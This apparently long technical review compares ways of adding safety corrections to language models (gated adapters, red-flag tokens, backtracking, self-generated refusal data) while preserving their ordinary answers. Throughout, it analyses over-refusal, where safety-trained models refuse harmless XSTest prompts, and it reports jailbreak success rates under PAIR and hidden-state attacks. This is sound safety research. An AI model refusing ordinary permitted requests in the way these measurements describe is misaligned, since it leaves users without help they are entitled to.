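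Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that 53.8 per cent of a small model's GSM8K solutions changed when it processed the problems in batches of 32 instead of one at a time. But no token changed when they repeated a run with the same setup. This noise would therefore disappear if the original and gated models ran on the same hardware with the same software and batch size.

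It could account for the differences of a point or two on the 9B model, but hardly for nine points on MMBench, where the original models score far below the results reported by Qwen, the team that develops them. Qwen reports 90.1 for the 9B model on a version of MMBench, while Ma and colleagues measure 69.44. For the 2B model, Qwen reports 83.3 with extended reasoning and 81.3 without it, while Ma and colleagues measure 64.36. DTR and IMMUNE raise the 9B model's score to 83.00 and 74.00, although they are safety methods and shouldn't make a model better at interpreting images. The most likely explanation for the low scores is that the original model often gives its answer in a form that the scoring software can't read, or reaches the length limit before giving one. A change in wording could then gain many points without any change in ability, but it would still be a change in the policy on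 harmless questions.

Preservation would be easy to check directly. At temperature 0, one can count the harmless prompts on which the original and gated models produce exactly the same tokens, and the responses in which the gate opens. Ma and colleagues report neither count, and no KL divergence on safe responses. Their evidence for preservation is benchmark averages, which correspond to the loosest of the three senses of "unchanged".

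They report false activations only as a share of all activations. On harmful SPA-VL requests and on MSSBench, they sorted the first activation in each response by its cause and judged between 3.87 and 7.95 per cent to be false alarms, depending on the model and the test. This share doesn't measure how often the gate disturbs safe responses. These tests contain few ordinary answers, so a gate that opened on one ordinary answer in ten could produce the same figure as one that opened on one in a thousand.

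Another of their experiments comes closer to giving a false-alarm rate. They wrote pairs of partial responses to XSTest prompts, one refusing or redirecting the request and one starting to comply, and ran the risk head on both. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged 92.0 per cent of the unsafe responses, and 88.5 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. With equal numbers of each kind, that implies it also flagged about 12 per cent of the safe responses, which would trigger unnecessary corrections. The rest would keep their original wording. These were responses to risky-looking prompts, and the false-alarm rate on a question about a recipe or a train could be much lower.

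### Failures that the gate misses

On the 9B model, always-on correction has the higher safety average despite its poor XSTest score because of its result on MSSBench. This test pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe picture. For example, a request for tips on practising handstands might come with a photo of a lawn or of a cliff edge. The score is the mean accuracy over the safe and unsafe cases, so a model that always helps or always refuses gets 50 per cent. The original model scores 52.33, the gated version 56.92 and the always-on version 66.12.

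The always-on adapter evidently helps the model tell safe pictures from unsafe ones. If it only made the model more cautious, it would lose as much on the safe pictures as it gained on the unsafe ones. The gated version has the same adapter, so the nine-point difference must come from when the gate switches it on. A likely reason is that no sentence in advice about handstands looks dangerous without the picture. The risk head learned from answers with a recognisable unsafe turn, and these answers may not have one.

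The MSSBench results also weaken the premise that failures are few. The original model's score is very close to 50, which means it either helps on most of the unsafe pictures or refuses on many of the safe ones. Correcting only a small number of responses can't fix either problem.

The gate makes little difference to deliberate attacks either. Under PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewords a harmful request from HarmBench, the success rate fell from 20.00 to 19.38 per cent after one attempt and from 25.31 to 24.06 per cent after ten. These percentages fit a set of 320 behaviours, which would mean that successes fell from 64 to 62 and from 81 to 77. Ma and colleagues don't report how the always-on adapter fares under the same attack, so the weakness could lie in the head, the adapter or both. CLEAR sets the strength of its adapter before the response begins, so it doesn't wait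 for the response to turn unsafe, but it has to judge from the prompt alone.

### What remains after the gate closes

A hard gate is supposed to restore the original policy when it closes, but whether it does depends on how the software stores the model's earlier computations. In a language model's attention layers, each token has a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to carry information from that token to later ones. The software normally caches these because recomputing them for the entire prefix at every step would be slow.

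An adapter changes the entries in the key-value cache. For a token with hidden state x, the original model stores xW as the key, while the adapted model stores x(W + Δ), where Δ is the adapter's change to the weights W. The adapted layers also output different hidden states, which changes the entries in every layer above them, including layers without an adapter. If the gate closes after eight corrected tokens and the software leaves the cache unchanged, the original weights compute the next token using the altered keys and values from those eight tokens. The resulting probabilities may differ from those the original model would give for the same text.

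Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, ran into this problem while looking for a fast way to switch adapters within a conversation. With an ordinary adapter, the software must process the whole conversation again before the adapter can write anything. Their version changes the weights only from the token at which it comes on:

K = xW for tokens before activation, and K = x(W + Δ) for tokens after it,

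with the same rule for values and for the queries that look them up. They prove that all internal states before activation are identical to the original model's, so the adapter can start at once from the existing cache. On long prompts this made it more than 20 times as fast as an ordinary adapter for most of the models they tried, with no consistent loss of accuracy.

The proof covers only the tokens before activation. Greenewald and colleagues state that the original model can't reuse what the adapter caches after activation, and that the software should reprocess that text. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) builds this rule into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The modified program labels cached blocks from after activation with the adapter's identity, so requests to the original model don't match them.

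Ma and colleagues don't say how SafeRI handles its cache. In their equations, the model processes the full prefix at each step with the adapter either on or off, which would restore the original policy exactly whenever the gate is closed. If the software instead carries one cache through the whole response, the model would use entries computed with the adapter on after it is turned off, and vice versa.

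The mismatch at opening arises because the adapter was on for the whole sequence during training, including the request and the pre-risk prefix, whereas in use it would start from the original model's cache. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) measured the effect of reusing a cache this way on a model with 1.7 billion weights. A mathematics adapter solved 54.4 per cent of 500 GSM8K problems when it processed the whole prompt itself, and 49.8 per cent when it switched to using the original model's cache just before answering. With a second training run, the loss was only 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. On questions about longer documents, another adapter lost 6.6 points at 2,000 tokens of context and 4.5 points at 8,000. These losses make it plausible that a safety adapter would correct less reliably from the original model's cache, though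 Rajput didn't test one.

Rajput's experiments don't cover the closing direction, in which the original model inherits a cache from the adapter. When a new version of an adapter replaces the old one, *LiveLoRA* (2026) repairs the running session's cache exactly. But its method relies on a boundary at the network's final block, and SafeRI's adapter is much lower, in the middle layers.

A simpler remedy would work for SafeRI. The software could save the original model's cache when the gate opens and, once it closes, run only the corrected tokens through the original model in a single pass. Qwen3.5 would need an extra step because three out of every four of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress the prefix into a fixed-size running state instead of storing an entry for each token. The software can't simply delete the corrected tokens from that state, so it would need to save a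 copy of the state before the adapter turns on. Greenewald and colleagues point out the same difficulty for state-space models, which also carry a running state.

None of this affects a response if the gate never opens. After a false alarm, a clean cache restores the original model's next-token probabilities given the text so far. But that text may now include "I should stop here" in the middle of a recipe, and the original model has to continue from there.

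## The same aim with a decision per prompt or a warning token

*CLEAR* uses a gate that sets the strength of a safety adapter from the prompt alone, before the first token. That setting stays fixed until the response ends, so the gate cannot intervene if the answer turns harmful partway through. Other researchers train the model itself, without a separate gate, to produce a special token when its own text turns harmful. These methods all try to leave safe answers unchanged, but they cannot all do so for the same answers.

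### One setting for the whole response

With *CLEAR*, a response takes three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt with the adapter off.
2. A small network takes the hidden states of the prompt's tokens from three middle and later layers and turns them into a single number g between 0 and 1.
3. The model reads the prompt again and writes the response, with each adapted layer computing (W + gΔW)h. Here h is the layer's input and ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights W.

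Every token passes through the same weights, so the cache never mixes entries from two versions of the model. This requires a second pass over the prompt. The gate adds about 2.1 million weights to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The training data come from WildJailbreak, a set of 261,559 labelled prompts, about half of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts are plain and others hide their purpose in a jailbreak. Likewise, some of the harmless ones are plain and others only look like jailbreaks. The gate learns from two losses. One is a weighted cross-entropy,

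−w · [y · ln g + (1 − y) · ln(1 − g)],

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and the weight w is larger for the prompts written like jailbreaks. The other compares each harmful prompt u in a batch with each harmless prompt s:

max(0, m − (g_u − g_s)).

With a margin m of 0.7, a harmful prompt that scores 0.8 and a harmless one that scores 0.4 add 0.3 to the loss, because their scores are 0.4 apart. Pairs where the harmless prompt scores higher get the most weight.

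The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses, such as refusals, redirections and general safety advice. Its loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus a penalty on the size of ΔW. Its training data, like that of SafeRI's adapter, contains no harmless questions, so harmless answers depend on the gate for protection.

### Mathematics kept, exam scores lost

In the table, lower is better for attack success and over-refusal. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine.

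| Model | Version | HarmBench attack success | XSTest over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| | Always-on adapter | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| | Gated adapter | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Original | 9.50 | 4.80 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 5.20 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
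| | Always-on adapter | 1.00 | 4.40 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| | Gated adapter | 0.00 | 9.60 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

On GSM8K, the always-on adapter loses about as much as full fine-tuning, and the gate avoids most of that loss on Llama. The gated Llama model is also almost as safe as the always-on version. Of 400 attacks, 2 succeeded against the gated model, compared with 129 against the original model. Whether training fewer weights protects ability elsewhere is disputed.

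The gate doesn't prevent a loss on MMLU, though. The gated Llama model loses 3.1 points, slightly more than either of the others. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Adding the gated adapter to an older Alpaca model also lowered its score, from 40.1 to 37.1. This may be because the gate opens partway on exam questions, some of which deal with medicine, crime or weapons. The scoring also compares the probabilities of a few fixed options, so a small shift can change which answer is chosen. But TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, uses the same kind of scoring, and the gated Llama model stays within 0.4 points of the original on that test.

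The gate doubles over-refusal on Gemma, from 12 to 24 of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. With the always-on adapter, Gemma refuses 11. This is probably because, when the gate misclassifies a harmless prompt as harmful, it switches on an adapter that has learned only how to respond to harmful prompts.

The gate's performance depends heavily on how it is built. When *CLEAR* trained the gate on Gemma with cross-entropy alone, without the pairwise loss, the GSM8K score was 36.9, and a gate that read a single layer gave 34.4. Both scores are below the always-on adapter's 38.2.

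The paper also reports results for representation rerouting, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states on harmful text while keeping them close to the original on harmless text. This change is always on. A Llama-3 model trained this way scored 76.4 on GSM8K and 66.2 on MMLU, and refused 2.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. It preserved ordinary behaviour better than the gated adapter on all three tests, but it was much less safe, with an attack success rate of 15.5 per cent.

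### How far the dial turns

*CLEAR* also adds a gated adapter to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The gate's accuracy in the table is its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher g than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model size | Gate accuracy | Average gap in g | Attack success, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
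| 0.5B | 0.78 | 0.09 | 22.50 / 0.25 | 31.46 / 32.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.07 | 6.25 / 0.25 | 51.40 / 51.71 |
| 3B | 0.92 | 0.09 | 15.50 / 0.25 | 63.23 / 62.85 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.24 | 29.00 / 2.00 | 82.18 / 82.18 |

The gate separates harmful from harmless prompts better on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on still larger ones, but the gaps are surprisingly small. On the smallest model, g averages only 0.09 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Attacks on that model almost always fail, so the adapter must have a real effect on harmful prompts, and its effect on harmless ones must be nearly as strong.

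Yet the mathematics scores barely change. Perhaps school mathematics gets a much lower g than the harmless prompts in this measurement. Or perhaps the adapter does little harm to Qwen's mathematics even when it is on, and the gate is not what preserves the scores. Running the same adapter with g fixed at 1 would show which explanation is right, but the paper compares the Qwen models only with their originals.

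Even a very accurate gate would change the token scores slightly, because its sigmoid never reaches zero. For small g, this change is roughly proportional to g, and the KL divergence from the original policy is roughly proportional to g². At g = 0.1, the divergence is about a hundredth of what the full adapter would cause, but these small divergences add up over a long response. A developer who wants to preserve the original policy exactly could set g to zero whenever it falls below a cutoff.

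One of the paper's experiments moves further from the original policy by adding a defence that pulls Gemma's hidden states towards a subspace fitted to harmless prompts. The defence is meant to stop an attacker who can alter those states directly. With it, attacks at the embedding, middle and final layers succeeded 0, 7.1 and 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54, 48 and 31 per cent for the always-on adapter. But the formula for the pull removes about a third of the part of a hidden state that lies outside the subspace, even when the gate score is average for a harmless prompt, so the defence would alter ordinary answers too.

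### A token that marks harmful text

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train the model to flag its own harmful responses. The model produces a reserved, previously unused token from its vocabulary whenever its response is harmful or about to become so. The company running the model watches for this token and blocks the response when it appears.

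The loss has three parts:

L = 8 · KL on harmless text + 1 · KL on text after the flag + 3 · flag loss.

The flag loss raises the probability of the flag at many positions in a harmful response, up to a randomly chosen one where the flag is inserted. One KL term trains the model to give the same probabilities as the original model on harmless conversations. The other trains it to continue a harmful response after the flag as the original would have without the flag. The training therefore doesn't teach refusal, and a flagged response is no safer unless someone blocks it.

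If the flag never appears, the user still gets text from the trained model, since nothing switches back to the original weights. The KL term on harmless text, which has the largest weight, is meant to limit how far the trained model drifts from the original. It covers only the 5,000 harmless prompts in the training data, so the trained model stays close to the original on other kinds of prompt only if this effect generalises.

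The software can detect the flag even if the model doesn't write it. Xhonneux and colleagues read the flag's probability at each step and raise the alarm when it exceeds 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model. The software could then exclude the flag when choosing the next token and scale up the probabilities of the other tokens. If training had changed only the flag's probability, this would restore the original policy exactly.

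Their plots show scores close to the original on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, a Llama model with three billion weights solved 61.0 per cent of the problems after training on that kind of problem, 62.2 per cent with the flag adapter added, and 59.4 per cent with the adapter applied twice. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so none of these differences means much.

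This adapter is always on and has rank 128, against rank 8 in *CLEAR*, yet it did no visible damage. It learns a much narrower task than a refusal adapter, which has to replace whole answers. This adapter only has to raise the probability of one unused token in harmful text, and training penalises it for changing anything else.

It is less clear how this method affects safe refusals. Because the flag loss also applies near the start of a response, the model partly learns to classify the prompt, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that the flag becomes more likely in refusals too. To reduce this, they skipped the first 16 tokens on two of their three models. Their robustness tests count either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence, so they don't measure how many safe refusals were flagged. A company that replaced every flagged response with a stock message would lose those refusals.

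### Taking text back

A flag can also tell the software to discard what the model has written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train a model to produce a reset token and then start again. The user sees only what follows the token. In the supervised stage, they minimise

−log p(reset, y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − log p(y⁺ | x),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ a safe answer and y⁻ an unsafe one. The model learns to abandon a bad start, but it gets no training towards writing one.

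A second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred response resets and then answers safely, while the rejected response stays unsafe. The second is meant to discourage needless resets. Its preferred response is safe, and its rejected response starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe. That rejected response is bad mainly because it ends unsafely. Neither kind of pair directly penalises replacing one safe answer with another. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would do so but did not try it.

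Their Llama model reset in 49.9 per cent of its responses to 1,033 safety prompts, or about 515. The same model trained without the reset token answered only about 54 of the prompts unsafely. Some of the extra resets may follow bad openings that the other model would have avoided, but many discard text that was already safe. In one response, the model uses a joke borrowed from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to refuse a request for a fake-news tutorial, then resets and refuses again in duller words.

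Unsafe answers fell from 5.2 to 1.5 per cent on Llama and from 10.8 to 6.1 per cent on Gemma. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, writing and reasoning, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 on Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues report that resets almost never occur on prompts unrelated to safety. As with the red flag, though, retrained weights still produce the ordinary text. Only DPO's reference model and a training mixture of nine parts general chat to one part safety limit the drift. An even mixture substantially reduced helpfulness without meaningfully improving safety.

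Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training pretrained models that had not yet learned to chat, so none of these figures measures drift from an existing safe policy.

Starting over discards pages of good text when only one sentence is bad, so *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to go back to the offending passage, replace it and carry on. Its Gemma 2 model scored 66.6 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 66.4 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the two scored the same on MATH, a set of harder problems. The training mixture included the training problems from both tests, so these scores may overstate how well the method preserves existing ability.

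A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), compared chat answers and got a very different result. The team trained a model on data made with the earlier recipe, and Gemini 2.0 judged its answers better than the standard model's in only 28.2 per cent of comparisons. They blamed generic, low-quality answers in the training data. When they instead took good answers from the model itself and inserted harmful passages for it to remove, the win rate rose to 49.4 per cent, almost a tie. A model can thus keep its mathematics scores while most of its ordinary answers get worse.

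The follow-up also puts a price on needless corrections. In its reinforcement learning stage, a response earns:

- +1 if it is safe throughout, or if the model removes a real violation and continues well;
- −1 if a violation remains and the model never backtracks;
- −0.5 if the model deletes text that was harmless;
- −0.2 if it removes a violation but continues badly.

Suppose that the text contains a violation with probability p and that corrections always succeed. The average reward is then p − 0.5(1 − p) for backtracking and (1 − p) − p for carrying on, so the reward for backtracking is higher only if p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. This gives the reward an implicit threshold, much like the explicit one in a gate. Even after a needless correction, the deleted text stays in the model's context, so it can still influence what follows.

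Training a model to recover may also change how it begins a response. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives an example where the original reasoning model starts planning a harmful article from its first token. After recovery training, the model refuses the same prompt without any unsafe reasoning. That is an improvement, but it means the training changed the policy well before the point where a recovery would have begun.

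Backtracking without any training avoids this. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) pauses generation at checkpoints and prompts the unmodified model to classify the text so far as harmless or harmful. If the model gives "harmful" too high a probability, the method discards the text and starts again from a safe opening. A response that passes every check comes entirely from the original policy.

### One decision or several hundred

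A gate that reads only the prompt can leave answers to harmless requests alone, but it also changes already-safe refusals of harmful ones. In *CLEAR*, the original Llama model responded safely to 271 of the 400 HarmBench behaviours. Even a perfect prompt gate would turn the adapter on for all 400, changing those 271 responses to correct the other 129. This ratio worsens as the original model gets safer. If a model already refuses 99.6 per cent of plainly harmful requests, the gate would alter about 250 good refusals for every failure it prevented. For this reason, Ma and colleagues decide at each token whether to intervene.

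Deciding early also has an advantage, because an adapter that is on from the first token can make a dangerous opening less likely, as the closest safe policy does. A token gate acts only after the response starts to look risky.

The two gates also differ in how false alarms affect answers. A prompt gate can raise only one per answer, but it affects the whole answer. A token gate leaves the text before a false alarm unchanged, but it can raise one at any token, so even a low per-token rate may affect many answers. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 26 per cent of harmless 300-token answers would contain at least one. At the same per-token rate, the real share would be lower, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and false alarms would cluster.

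Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, combine the two kinds of decision. The original model first rates the danger of the prompt, which sets a strength α of 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for the rest. A small safety-trained model then runs alongside it. At each token, the software measures the total variation I between the two models' next-token probabilities and adds it to a running total that leaks:

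v ← (1 − 1/τ)v + I.

When v reaches a threshold, the software picks the next token from a blend of the original model (weight 1 − α) and the safety model (weight α), and resets v. At all other steps, it uses the original model's choice.

The weakness is that the two models can disagree for reasons other than safety. A one-billion-weight model will often disagree with an eight-billion-weight one about a mathematics problem because the smaller model is worse at mathematics. If the disagreement stays at I, the total climbs towards τI, so even mild disagreement can trip the gate if it lasts.

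With the gate, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.5 to 78.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 21.5 to 17.8 for Vicuna, an older chat model, while Qwen3 stayed at about 93. Blending at every token lowered Llama's accuracy much further, to 68.7. The gate also raised errors on XSTest for all three models, most of all for Llama, from 15.6 to 21.8 per cent.

A school mathematics problem should get the lower strength. At α = 0.1, the safety model can change the original model's choice of token only if the original's two most likely tokens are within about 0.11 of each other in probability. The losses on Llama and Vicuna suggest that these occasional changes can spoil a solution, even though they happen only where the original model was already unsure.

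## Second view: train throughout, on the model's own safe answers

The adapters in SafeRI and *CLEAR* learned only from corrections, so both systems need a gate to stop them from changing ordinary answers. Other researchers would drop the gate and change the training data. They argue that safety training spoils harmless answers because its examples come from another source, usually a larger model or a fixed template, and the trained model drifts towards that source's policy. If the model itself wrote the examples, training could act on every response and still leave the harmless ones almost unchanged.

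Lee and colleagues make the fullest case for this view with ThinkSafe. They work with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

### Why a model's own answers hardly move it

Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of each token in an example and lowers the scores of the alternatives. If the model gives a token probability p, its score gets a push of 1 − p when the token appears in the example and −p when another token appears in its place. Suppose p is 0.7. If the model writes the examples, the token gets +0.3 seven times in ten and −0.7 three times in ten, so the average push is zero. If another author writes them and uses the token only half the time, the average push is −0.2, and training continues until the model writes like that author.

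The model's own answers are still useful in training. Once the refusals in the dataset start to change the model, the updates from its ordinary answers no longer cancel out, and they pull it back towards its original policy. Removing the few answers that a safety filter rejects barely disturbs this balance. Training then targets the original policy conditioned on safety, which is the safe policy closest to the original.

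The balance is imperfect in practice. Lee and colleagues sample their training answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and turns a 70:30 choice into roughly 80:20. Training on these answers therefore nudges the model towards choices it already preferred.

### How ThinkSafe builds its dataset

1. Take harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset, and keep a frozen copy of the model.
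2. Let the frozen copy answer each harmless prompt as usual.
3. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
4. Discard every answer that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judges unsafe.
5. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers of both kinds, paired with the original prompts, so that it learns to refuse without the instruction.

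Without the instruction, the dataset would contain few useful refusals. Lee and colleagues tried a version that samples five plain answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the model handles safely 95 per cent of the time survives this test 77 per cent of the time, while one that it handles safely half the time survives only 3 per cent of the time. The dataset therefore consists mostly of prompts that need no correction. On Qwen3-8B, this version left the safety average at 21.3, against 19.6 before training and 4.5 with the instruction. (The safety average is the mean of three harmful-response rates and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better.)

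However, the instruction also changes which refusals the model writes. Suppose the original model's safe answers to some harmful prompt divide equally between curt refusals and refusals that offer help, and nine in ten are curt under the instruction. The KL divergence of the instructed refusals from the model's own safe answers is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Lee and colleagues call the average of this distortion H and prove that

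H ≤ average of ln(1 + V),

where V measures how unevenly the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the safe answers (the variance of the multipliers divided by the square of their mean). In the example V is 0.64, which gives a bound of 0.49. If the instruction made every safe answer more likely by the same factor, V and H would both be zero.

This lets them compare ThinkSafe with data from an external teacher model. If λ is the share of harmful prompts, the teacher's data are further from the original policy than ThinkSafe's by

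(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH,

where G_b and G_h are the KL divergences of the teacher's safe answers from the model's own on harmless and harmful prompts. The model's own data are therefore closer unless the instruction distorts the refusals badly. The paper doesn't estimate H or V, so it leaves open whether this condition holds. It does report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, with 1 meaning fully predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 and those of STAR-1, a teacher-written dataset, 7.35. Part of that gap must come from the low sampling temperature, which makes any text more predictable.

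The distortion also affects refusals that were already safe. ThinkSafe adds the instruction to every harmful prompt, so an instructed refusal can replace one that the model would have written without the instruction. A developer could avoid this by sampling without it first and adding it only when the answer is unsafe.

### The same adapter with different data

Lee and colleagues report that they train an always-on LoRA adapter of rank 32 on two of the matrices in each attention layer in all their experiments, including the baselines, which otherwise keep the settings of their original papers. The rows below therefore differ mainly in their data. DirectRefusal pairs 1,000 harmful prompts with a fixed short thought and a bare refusal. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, including harmless ones, written by the 685-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1.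 The reasoning average covers GSM8K, two harder math problem sets and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Training data | HarmBench harmful responses | XSTest over-refusal | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None (original) | 68.44 | 5.20 | 44.95 |
| | DirectRefusal | 43.85 | 83.60 | 40.62 |
| | STAR-1 | 56.64 | 22.40 | 41.69 |
| | SafeChain | 58.64 | 0.00 | 39.86 |
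| | ThinkSafe | 40.37 | 6.40 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (original) | 38.21 | 0.80 | 74.47 |
| | DirectRefusal | 33.06 | 32.00 | 74.29 |
| | STAR-1 | 33.72 | 6.80 | 74.62 |
| | SafeChain | 43.69 | 2.00 | 73.93 |
| | ThinkSafe | 9.63 | 2.80 | 77.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None (original) | 52.33 | 0.40 | 67.68 |
| | DirectRefusal | 32.39 | 50.00 | 62.94 |
| | STAR-1 | 21.26 | 12.00 | 64.51 |
| | SafeChain | 44.52 | 1.60 | 64.07 |
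| | ThinkSafe | 27.08 | 1.60 | 67.57 |

The smallest model originally refused 13 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. It refused 209 after training on bare refusals and 16 after ThinkSafe. In both cases an adapter acts on every response, so having an adapter always on can't be the whole cause of over-refusal.

Training the 4B model on bare refusals keeps its reasoning average within 0.2 points of the original, but the model refuses 80 harmless prompts instead of 2. A developer who checked only the reasoning average would miss that damage.

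SafeChain uses the same prompts as ThinkSafe, but the model being trained doesn't write the answers. It causes hardly any over-refusal, but reasoning falls by 5.1 points on the smallest model and 3.6 on the DeepSeek model. Including harmless examples therefore seems to prevent over-refusal whoever writes them, and using the model's own answers seems to protect its reasoning. However, training on another author's answers doesn't always harm reasoning, since SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning average from 76.08 to 78.68, slightly more than ThinkSafe did.

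A cleaner test of whether it matters which model wrote the data is to have two models of similar size swap datasets. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on data that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had written with the same instruction. It fell to about 42 per cent, well below the DeepSeek model's own score of 53.8 per cent, so imitating a weaker reasoner doesn't fully explain the loss.

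ThinkSafe increases refusals of harmless prompts from 31 to 56 out of 2,250 across the nine models in the main results. The rate is still low, but it has nearly doubled. Lee and colleagues write that over-refusal often ends up below the original model's, but this happens for only one of the nine. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the reasoning average rises from 53.77 to 57.30. Users may welcome that gain, but it also shows that the policy on harmless prompts has changed.

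The safety results seem more reliable. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the data and judged whether responses were harmful, which could make the method look better than it is, but filtering with a different classifier gave almost the same HarmBench score on the smallest model (39.04). On Qwen3-32B, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses from 35.71 to 10.47 per cent and left reasoning almost unchanged, but over-refusal rose from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent.

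Over-refusal figures for the baselines vary a lot between papers. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, Lee and colleagues measure 2.4 per cent after training on STAR-1 and zero with another method, SafePath. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 36.4 and 41.2 per cent for safety-tuned versions of the same model labelled STAR-1 and SafePath. Lee and colleagues trained their own copies with small adapters, which may change the model less than the original recipes do. If so, their comparison understates the damage these datasets can do, and some of ThinkSafe's own mild effect may come from the adapter.

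### Refusals that damage mathematics

A model can get worse at mathematics when trained on refusals without reasoning, even if the dataset also includes the model's own complete answers to harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals and left the harmless answers complete. The reasoning average fell from 77.2 to 57.8 for Qwen3-4B and from 67.6 to 64.1 for the DeepSeek 8B model. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's reasoning, although the experiment can't confirm this.

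Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, have the target model rewrite the refusals in a safety dataset that someone else wrote. The model puts each chain of reasoning, and then each answer, in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens, or the model comments on the task instead of doing it, the researchers keep the original text. They then train all the weights of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model that starts with a reasoning average of 57.8 and a safety rate of only 38.3 per cent (higher is safer).

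| Dataset | Reasoning, as written | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, as written | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording DirectRefusal recovers 30 points on reasoning, even though the dataset contains no mathematics. The gain from rewording STAR-1, whose examples already contain full reasoning, is much smaller. Training on any of the three reworded datasets still leaves the model 9 to 16 points below where it started.

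Xie and colleagues tested whether distance from the original policy explains the loss by varying the number of unaltered examples and the share of rewritten ones. As they increased the number of unaltered DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. When they held the total at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. In both experiments, the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems were less like the original model's when accuracy was lower. The trend is convincing, but the exact figures are less so, because accuracy after training on 600 unaltered examples was 16.4 per cent in the first experiment and 29.0 per cent in the second.

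They also trained a small adapter on the rewritten data at a fifth of the learning rate (the size of each update). The reasoning score was 59.2, slightly above the original model's, and the safety score was 98.7. The matching run on unaltered data is not a useful comparison, because its safety scores on the three main tests are identical to the untrained model's, which suggests that the adapter learned very little. The size of the updates, or which weights were trained, may therefore account for much of the loss that remained after rewriting.

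Refusing is very easy to teach. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 raised safety to 98.2 per cent, but cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 100 to 30.2 per cent. The examples were in their original wording, so we can't tell from this result whether rewriting prevents over-refusal.

### Fresh samples and forgetting

ThinkSafe generates its data once, from the original model, so the examples become less typical of the model as training changes it. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new answers from the current model at every step, which makes it on-policy. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science and tool use. Across dozens of runs, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its older abilities almost intact under reinforcement learning, even without a KL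 penalty. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those abilities.

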